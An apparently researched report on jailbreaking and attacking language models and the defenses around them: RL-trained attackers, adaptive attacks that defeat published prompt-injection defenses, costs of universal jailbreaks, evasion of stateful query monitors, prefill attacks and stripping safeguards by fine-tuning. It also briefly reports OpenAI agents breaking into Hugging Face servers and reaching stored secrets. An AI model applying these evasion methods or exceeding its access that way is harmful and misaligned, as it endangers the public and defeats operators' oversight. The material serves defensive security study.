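In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law, starting from the fact that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose one request has a 1% chance of success per try and another has a 0.01% chance. After 100 tries, the chances of at least one success are 63% and 1%. After 10,000, they are nearly 100% and 63%. The average rises slowly, from 32% to 82%, because the easy request succeeds early and leaves the hard one. In Biroli's model, the exponent grows with the number of tries, so a defender who extrapolates a fixed power law will underestimate an attacker who can make many tries. Hughes and colleagues had noticed something similar when their forecasts were consistently too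 low for the models that turned out to be easiest to jailbreak. Biroli's evidence comes from five open models with three to nine billion weights, and mostly from adding noise to the embeddings, which an API customer can't do.

### Training a model to attack

PAIR's attacker model does not carry over what it learns from one attack to the next. Reinforcement learning produces lasting improvement by adjusting the attacker model's weights. A program scores each attack, and training makes high-scoring attacks more likely.

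OpenAI reported in December 2025 that it had trained an attacker this way to find prompt injections in its own browser agent. In one attack described by The Decoder, text hidden in an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office message the user had asked for. According to OpenAI, the agent now catches this attack and asks the user what to do. The company still called prompt injection an open problem and expected to work on it for years.

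An attacker trained with reinforcement learning needs at least a few successes to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that earlier attackers trained this way never learned to beat the strongest models, because no attempt succeeded and so none earned a reward. It names one reported exception, GPT-Red, an internal OpenAI model trained by playing against itself. OpenAI has released neither the model nor the details of its training.

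One way around the problem is to use a graded score. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model on the probabilities from an open safety classifier, then used it on chat models. It got more unsafe replies than PAIR in four of six tests and used fewer queries in all six. The method requires a classifier that returns scores, but doesn't require scores from the chat model.

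### Testing twelve defenses

Developers often test a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this is misleading because a real attacker will adapt to the defense. They took 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers, and attacked each with methods they expected to work well on it:

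| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions around the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80% and 95% |

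The researchers used four kinds of attacker: gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and people. They tried gradients, in the form of GCG, only on RPO, where the success rate was 96%, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended working directly with the words. (*Claudini*'s stronger gradient algorithms came out the following year.)

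The automated search kept a pool of attacks. In each round, a language model read some earlier attempts, along with the target's replies and a critic model's scores from 1 to 10, and wrote new versions. The researchers didn't use log probabilities here because they found them unhelpful as a score. Against Meta-SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection, the search succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 5% for a standard fixed attack. Successful searches took a median of 37 queries.

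However, some of these attackers saw more than the target's text replies. The reinforcement learning attacks on most of the defenses used the probability that the target assigned to the reply the attacker wanted. Many commercial APIs no longer return such probabilities. In the tests of detectors, the search received the detector's confidence score. These results are good evidence that the defenses fail, but weaker evidence of what an ordinary API customer could do.

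Success rates also depended heavily on the model behind the defense. Most of the highest figures come from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 3.3. With GPT-5 Mini and no added defense, the fixed attack never worked and the search succeeded 75% of the time. With a defense added, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would raise these rates.

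In the human test, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario and the search had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

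Even so, people did much better against language models than they would have against image models. Nasr and colleagues note that simple gradient algorithms broke image defenses far more effectively than any person could, while expert attackers still find language model jailbreaks that automated methods miss.

Nasr and colleagues count a defense as broken if any strong attacker gets through, but a broken defense may still slow attackers down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, 11.1% of human contestants' submissions succeeded without the MELON defense and 0.4% with it. On most models, though, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard defense than without it, perhaps because the contestants had improved or more skilled ones had taken part.

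### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

Someone planning an attack will probably have many questions, so a single harmful answer may be little use to them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) from FAR.AI therefore looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests of the same kind. They tested four flagship models in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

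The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each combination had to pass two small tests in a domain before the researchers tried it on all 72 of that domain's requests. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

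| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by the expert | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 if one exists |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model. Someone who knows which building blocks tend to work would therefore need very few tries.

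The costs of $58 and $278 are the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one, tests each candidate on eight requests, and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. This estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. For cyberattacks on Grok, the simple average was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), while the estimate for a single jailbreak was $206.

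That announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, since neither the random search nor the expert's combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The random search produced none for Gemini in biology either.

The $14,000 figure comes from a statistical rule. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would. The researchers then calculated the cost of finding one successful attack at that rate. The result is $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which the search found no successful attack, so it reflects the size of the test and can't show which of the two strongest models is safer.

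Timm and colleagues describe the leaderboard as a minimum standard that doesn't certify any model as secure. Some of its limits make the models look safer than they are. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so no attacker could revise a prompt after reading the reply, as PAIR does. The researchers left out such adaptive attacks because of their cost, although they consider them particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their automated graders also missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people identified in a sample of 600 replies, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks.

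Other limits could instead make the attacks look easier or more useful than they are. The cost figures leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, because they are for an attacker who already has it. The graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were accurate or would help an attacker.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI security company publishes, has figures for newer models. It measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds:

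| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, about 50 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. At 5.7%, about 12 would. Attempts aren't independent, though, because some requests are much harder than others and an operator may close the account. One success is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's results.

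Gray Swan also runs competitions for human attackers. Its tracker lists 4,508 testers who made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About a quarter of the testers succeeded at least once. In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Why do hosted models differ so much?

All four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard have secret weights, and the researchers tested each one through its developer's API with the same set of attacks. Two models resisted every attack, while the other two had dozens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks. Neither hidden weights nor the choice of attacks can explain the difference in results.

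Differences within a single model are even stronger evidence. Grok 4.5 had cheap universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons but none for biological ones, although the weights and the API were the same for both. Its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had ten in biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that, for one model, his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

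Developers appear to get this protection by working on specific dangers. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. The team had jailbroken every model it had tested. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered defenses.

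Uneven protection also limits how much misuse any one company can prevent. If Claude refuses a request, the attacker can take it to Grok, so when several models can give the same help, how hard it is to get depends on the least protected of them.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, argued that attackers use simpler methods in practice. The phishers who cropped and blurred images to get past a commercial detector fit this view, and so do the results for language models. An attacker who can find a reusable jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, or copy most of one from a forum, has little reason to rent computers and run a gradient-based attack such as GCG on a surrogate model.

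Recorded misuse provides little direct evidence. Timm and colleagues list several cases from 2025 and 2026, including a soldier who used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas, the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of AI models, and a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. They also mention mass shootings, citing a news report on claims in a lawsuit. They don't mention gradients in any of these cases, but they also don't say whether the models refused any requests or, if so, how the users got past the safeguards. Someone asking ordinary questions about vehicles or computer networks may not need a jailbreak.

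Some gradient attacks could also be missing from the record. A gibberish suffix would stand out in an operator's logs, but an attacker could use a surrogate model to compute a readable prompt that might look as if a person wrote it.

The 2022 claim is therefore probably right about most attackers so far, especially where safeguards are weak. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker would do against the best-defended models, where low-effort fixed attacks fail. Even against those models, the attacker may try automated search before gradients, as the UK AI Security Institute did against two deployed safety classifiers.

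## What can the operator of an API detect and stop?

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak through an API sends every failed attempt to the company that runs the model. The company can log these attempts, limit how many each account makes, and ban accounts that look suspicious. It can also add safety classifiers, remove features that help attackers, and fix a weakness for all customers at once. A company that publishes its weights loses nearly all of these options. It can still supply a safety classifier and release a corrected model, but users can leave out the classifier and keep running the old model.

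Logs are most useful against attacks that take many queries. Each query may look harmless by itself, so the operator has to examine the queries together.

### Comparing each picture with earlier ones

Attacks on image classifiers, such as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, send thousands of nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this pattern:

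1. A small neural network turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy.
2. The detector compares the new list with those of the same account's earlier pictures and finds the 50 closest.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, the detector flags the query and the operator closes the account.

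Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. An honest customer who sent 10,000 pictures would get about ten flags. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate.

In tests on small photographs, the Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 flags. An attack that estimates gradients took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off one flag per 51 queries, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures to compare with and clears the history after each flag. The attacks still succeeded every time if the attacker opened a new account after each ban, but this required hundreds or thousands of accounts. When the researchers disguised the queries to avoid detection, their best attack needed 97 accounts and succeeded 76% of the time.

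Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their detector compares each picture with recent pictures from all customers, so it has to be fast. It uses hashes, which are numbers that a program computes from pieces of data. Identical pieces always give the same hash, and pieces that differ at all give unrelated ones. Blacklight makes a fingerprint of each picture as follows:

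1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 brightness levels, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Put all the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighboring values (50 for large pictures).
3. Hash each run together with a secret number, and keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.
4. Flag the picture if more than 25 of its hashes match those of one earlier picture.

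A 32 × 32 color picture has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20, each with its own hash. Changing one value alters at most 20 of these hashes, so two nearly identical pictures usually have nearly identical fingerprints. An attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't work out which hashes are in the fingerprint.

Blacklight detected every attack in the main tests, usually within two to seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took up to 48 on average. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures set off a false alarm. The table compares it with the earlier detector on small photographs, against attackers who kept going after being caught:

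| Attack | Queries flagged by earlier detector | Queries flagged by Blacklight | Attack success against earlier detector | Attack success against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradients | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

Blacklight rejects the queries it flags instead of banning the account that sent them. Li and colleagues chose this because a persistent attacker will have other accounts, and because an honest customer loses only one query to a false alarm. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 GB, and the operator can delete them every day. An attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the next deletion would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack.

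### When attackers adapt

A rejection also reveals to the attacker that the last query was too similar to an earlier one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used rejections to learn how different their queries had to be, then adjusted standard attacks to keep the queries that different. On small photographs protected by Blacklight, the success rate rose from 0% to 99% for attacks using estimated gradients, 98% for the Boundary Attack and 82% for HopSkipJump. On full-size photographs, attacks using estimated gradients succeeded every time, but the two answer-only attacks reached 38% and 50%. The extra queries cost at most about $18 per picture at typical prices.

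A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but each adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Feng and colleagues also attacked the detector that bans accounts, and hardly needed to adapt their attacks. Some of these were much more efficient than the attacks in the original tests, so an attacker needed an average of only 2 to 21 accounts.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of such detectors. The number of false alarms also depends on what honest customers send. In tests reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), Blacklight received 100 harmless sequences of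 camera stills that shared the same background. It flagged all 100 at low resolution and 96 at high resolution.

Lee and colleagues added a second check to distinguish attacks from series of camera stills. It tracks the probability that the classifier gives to one label over a series of similar pictures. For camera stills, this probability should vary at random from one picture to the next. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift, which a statistical test can detect. The operator can run this check even if the API returns only labels, because the model still computes the probabilities. With both checks, the detector flagged all 200 attack sequences and none of the camera sequences.

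Its resistance to adaptive attackers is less certain. The researchers used Feng and colleagues' method to attack the first check, which looks for similar pictures, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same test, every attack on small photographs protected by Blacklight also failed, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so the new test may have used a weaker version of the attack. The second check doesn't make the detector harder to evade, because it can only cancel alarms that the first check raises. An attacker who gets past either check avoids detection.

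### Monitoring traffic in batches

Repeated queries to a language model are harder to detect. An attacker can word the same request in many ways, and a class of honest pupils may ask a homework tutor about the same problem on the same evening.

The UK AI Security Institute's attack on two deployed safety classifiers used only their allow-or-block answers, but it was conspicuous because the classifiers flagged many of its queries. The institute notes that its test accounts were exempt from bans and that the companies would probably have banned ordinary accounts. The attack is therefore good evidence that the classifiers were vulnerable, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have completed it. The institute recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one on its own.

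Whether an operator can detect an attack depends largely on how many accounts the attacker has. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries. To finish in a week, a single account would have to send about one query per second, day and night. With 1,000 accounts, each would send about 660 queries, or one every 15 minutes, which could look like a busy customer's normal use.

With a limit of 100 queries per day, the 660,000-query attack would take 18 years from one account, but only a week from 1,000 accounts. That limit would also be too strict for many businesses. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition API allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute, enough to complete the attack in about six hours.

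Bans based on the number of flags would be harder to avoid. Suppose the classifiers flagged a third of the queries, and the operator banned any account with ten flags. The attack would produce 220,000 flags, so the attacker would need about 22,000 accounts. If identity checks raised the price of a usable account to $5, the accounts would cost $110,000, compared with the $330 that UK AISI spent on queries. The operator could raise the attacker's costs further by banning groups of accounts linked by signs such as a shared payment card or similar prompts. But a low limit on flags would also ban some honest biologists, so a person would probably have to review the bans.

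In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper behind UK AISI's recommendation, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) call for several layers of monitoring, some in real time and some after the fact, and accept that individual interactions will sometimes get through. UK AISI doesn't think better classifiers alone will solve the problem, because the attack is a general search method and doesn't rely on one flaw. The researchers gave both companies at least six weeks' notice before publishing, and the companies developed countermeasures that they could apply on their own servers without customers installing anything.

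In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, including members of the institute, tested batch monitoring against such attacks in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Their monitor groups queries by meaning, regardless of account. An embedding model turns each query into a list of numbers, and the query joins the group with the most similar average, or starts a new group if none is close enough. Once a group has five queries, a language model reads a sample and judges whether they look like an attack. If so, the monitor blocks the group and every later query that falls into it. The attacker then gets only refusals, which provide no information to guide the search.

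The researchers tested the monitor on 35 harmful requests. It reduced the success rate of UK AISI's attack from 77% to 0%, and that of PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts for another, from 80% to 9%. But when the researchers adapted the attacks to keep their queries from being grouped or the groups from looking harmful, success rates rose to between 97% and 100%. They also found that an attacker could make the monitor block groups of harmless queries from ordinary users.

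The tests behind these success rates favored the attacker. In one of the adapted attacks, the attacker knew the monitor's settings, and the monitor had no information about accounts. Sabolić and colleagues also counted a jailbreak as successful once the query got past the defense, without checking whether a model would answer it. A company could combine grouping with account records and payment details, which might make the adapted attacks harder, but nobody has yet published a test of that combination against them.

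### Misuse without an obvious search

Some misuse doesn't involve a long series of similar queries. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can make progress on dangerous tasks by splitting them into small requests that seem harmless and sending each one separately. The paper describes defenses that keep a history of queries as a promising countermeasure.

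A monitor that keeps a conversation's history can still misjudge it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that updates a harmfulness score after each message. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 of those (88%). It raised false alarms in 15.1% of the other conversations, slightly more often than it raised alarms in the jailbroken ones (12.1%). The monitor relied on harmfulness building up from message to message, but when an attack divides up a task, each message can look polite and harmless.

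An operator can also monitor the model's internal values as it works. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested such a monitor against an automated attacker, which had already found at least one successful attack for 77 of 88 kinds of harmful behavior. When the researchers replayed those attacks, the monitor caught every successful one for all but 16 of the 77 behaviors. The attacker had received no feedback from the monitor, so one that could adapt to it would probably do better. Someone running a downloaded model could use the same monitor, but a person who intends to misuse the model would turn it off.

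### Attacks prepared elsewhere

All this monitoring depends on seeing the attacker's queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches on a surrogate model, so the target's operator may see only the finished input. Chen and colleagues state that their detector can't, by definition, detect attacks that need no earlier queries to the target.

They proposed combining it with a second defense, which trains the model on adversarial examples computed on several other models. A one-step transfer attack made their ordinary classifier mislabel 73.8% of pictures, but the one trained this way mislabeled only 14.4%. The training also nearly doubled the error rate on unaltered pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

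The operator has a better chance of noticing an attacker who builds a surrogate from the target's own answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares blocks of API traffic with normal traffic and flags those with an unusual mix of queries. The detector flagged 0.3% of normal blocks and every block that came entirely from an attacker. The average detection rate was 90.5% when the results included blocks that mixed attackers' and honest users' queries. An attacker who instead downloads an open-weight model as the surrogate sends the target no queries at this stage.

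Using the finished attack can leave evidence too. If an attacker adds the same universal suffix to many requests, an operator who finds it once can search the logs for it and block it. The block comes too late to prevent the first harmful answers, and an attacker who needs only one answer may never repeat the suffix.

### Closing a feature: response prefilling

Even without detecting attacks, the operator can make them harder by removing a feature that attackers use, as companies did when they stopped returning log probabilities. Response prefilling is another such feature. A program that uses a chatbot's API normally sends the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. With prefilling, it also sends the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

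Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to developers and described it as unique to Claude. Developers could use it to skip introductory remarks, keep Claude in character in a role-play, or get data in a fixed format. For example, if the developer starts the reply with an opening bracket, the model will usually continue with a list instead of a chatty sentence.

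Letting callers prefill the model's reply can also help an attacker, who can write the start of an agreeing reply directly instead of searching for a suffix that produces it, as GCG does.

Anthropic no longer allows prefilling on its newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return an error. The restriction also applies when customers reach Claude through other companies. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), release notes from a maker of software for AI agents, lists Amazon's and Google's cloud services among the affected routes. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a Databricks customer, cormierjohn, reported the same error with Claude Opus 4.7. The error message states that the model doesn't support prefilling and that the conversation must end with a user message.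 It doesn't explain why, so security may not have been Anthropic's only reason.

The change caused trouble for some honest users. In *Bug*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity complained that Claude kept failing with this error partway through long tasks and had used up 130 credits without producing anything useful. Anthropic offers other ways to control the format of a reply, such as structured outputs, but developers have to rewrite programs that relied on prefilling.

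Callers can also alter earlier parts of a conversation, because they send the history back with each request. Anthropic has begun to restrict this too, and on certain models and accounts its API returns an error if anything before a block of Claude's earlier reasoning has changed. Callers can still send the altered history if they leave out that reasoning, so the check makes such changes less useful but doesn't prevent them.

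Nobody can enforce a ban on prefilling, where the caller writes the start of the model's reply, once people have downloaded the model. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and the software around it marks which words came from the user and which from the model. Anthropic can make its servers reject prefilled replies, but someone who runs a model on their own computer controls that software and can start the reply however they like.

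Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested more than 20 ways of prefilling a model's response and found that such attacks worked consistently on all the major open-weight models of the time. The publisher of an open-weight model can still train it to refuse after a bad beginning. Some large reasoning models resisted generic prefilled openings but remained vulnerable to openings tailored to them.

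## How far can restricted access be relied on for security?

Blocking queries, banning accounts and removing features help only while attackers have no copy of the model to run themselves. A hosted model's security therefore depends partly on keeping its weights secret. An old rule in cryptography, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak because many people have to know them. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can replace it within minutes.

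### Are weights like a key?

Some properties of model weights make them easier to keep secret. The US research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to protect weights, and focused on them partly because a model's architecture is much harder to keep secret. Many employees need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read them directly. A company can therefore keep them on a few closely watched machines and limit how fast data leaves those machines. If the only link out carried one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days.

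Model weights are also worth stealing, because reproducing a leading model without them takes the training data, the methods and an enormous amount of computation. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

But a company can't disable stolen weights by replacing them, as a bank can with a stolen key. Training a replacement model is also very expensive. The reported costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The stolen copy might even help with attacks on the replacement, since attacks tend to transfer better between related models.

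Keeping weights secret also protects a model less than keeping a key secret protects an encrypted message. Someone who intercepts a well-encrypted message learns almost nothing from it without the key. But anyone with an account can query a hosted model, and hiding its weights doesn't remove its adversarial inputs.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer should not depend on keeping the weights secret, though secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer of security. Without the weights, a jailbreaker has to work through surrogate models or send queries that the operator can see. A test based on this principle is whether a safeguard would still work if the attacker had the weights. A refusal fails this test if it holds only because nobody has searched for the right input.

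Some defenses around a model use a secret key. The Blacklight detector, for example, mixes a secret number into its image fingerprints. The operator can publish the rest of the method and change the number every day.

### How companies lose the secret

The clearest case of restricted access failing is LLaMA, a language model that Meta built in 2023. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. Someone then put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall it. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from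 the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024.

People got LLaMA without breaking into Meta, and several later incidents also involved people who already had some access. In 2025, US prosecutors brought new charges of economic espionage and trade secret theft against a former Google employee. They alleged that he took information about the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains its models, which is not the same as taking the weights.

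In April 2026, a small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model on limited release, on the day the company announced it. According to Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks. It could use the model only as a customer would, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which would not have been possible if the group had obtained the weights.

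The attacker may also be a model that the company itself runs. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) describes how OpenAI's own agents broke into 41 servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and access keys. The article doesn't report any theft of weights, but a company that restricts which employees can reach the weights now has to restrict its agents' access just as carefully.

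None of these incidents from 2025 and 2026 is a known theft of a leading model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose little about such incidents, according to Hurel and colleagues.

The RAND report describes 38 distinct kinds of attack and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people reach them, watching for insider threats, and encrypting the weights even while the model is running. RAND considered most of these measures feasible within about a year, but said that leading companies had not yet fully adopted them. It concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the measures needed to do so might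 take five years to develop.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3 of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not states with greater resources. Restricted access therefore protects much better against an ordinary criminal than against an intelligence agency, which might steal the weights and then run gradient attacks in private.

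Companies can also change their promises to improve security. Anthropic used to commit to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards and security in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced that policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, the company now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it could fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of the measures affected.

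### Is a closed model harder to misuse?

According to a summary published with Xander Davies's December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies didn't give that number in the talk, but it matches a comparison in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the same month. The institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours, 15 times as long, for a closed one.

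The factor of 15 is best read as the gap between a weak defense and a strong one. The closed model in that comparison was well defended, so the ratio combines the effect of hidden weights with the effect of everything else its developer did. The institute notes that models from less well-defended providers took about as little time to break as open-weight models. Access to the weights also can't explain the 30-fold gap between biological and other requests to a single model.

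To isolate the effect of hidden weights, researchers would have to give two groups of attackers the same model behind the same classifiers and monitoring, but give only one group the weights. The institute's comparison wasn't designed that way. Its measure is also rough, as Davies says, because it depends on who the experts are and which attacks they already know.

An open-weight model can also be vulnerable to attacks that don't require access to its weights. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro only through its developer's API. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, and the jailbroken model remained nearly as capable as before. One of the attacks was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model. It worked unchanged, and the researchers estimated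 that it took about 15 minutes of effort.

DeepSeek could fix this on its own servers, but not in copies people have downloaded. A developer that hides its weights can repair every copy, but it still has to make the repair.

### Removing the safeguards

Someone with the weights seldom needs a jailbreak, because they can train the model further until it stops refusing. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights. They used one graphics card and spent less than $200, and the model's refusal rate fell to about 1%. Anyone with such a copy can ask it questions directly and get the same answers without optimizing a suffix with GCG.

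Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer sells fine-tuning. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using only ten training examples. The operator of such a service can at least inspect the training data and test the fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it.

With open weights, people can misuse their own copy of a model by fine-tuning it, without needing a jailbreak. Fine-tuning changes only their copy, so adversarial inputs are still useful against other people's copies, and open weights make those inputs easier to compute. Suppose a company builds a shopping assistant on an open-weight model, and the owner of a web page wants it to recommend a particular toaster. The page's owner can't retrain the company's copy, but can download the same model, compute gradients on it, and hide the resulting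 text in the page as a prompt injection. This is close to a white-box attack, because the two copies differ only in whatever the company has changed. An operator who uses an open-weight safety classifier is exposed in the same way.

Developers have few ways to protect an open-weight model from retraining. The AI Security Institute describes early evidence that removing some harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact, though it isn't yet clear how precisely this works in practice. Few developers seem to test for the problem. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four kinds of evaluation they consider suited to such models. One family met all four,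 and most met none.

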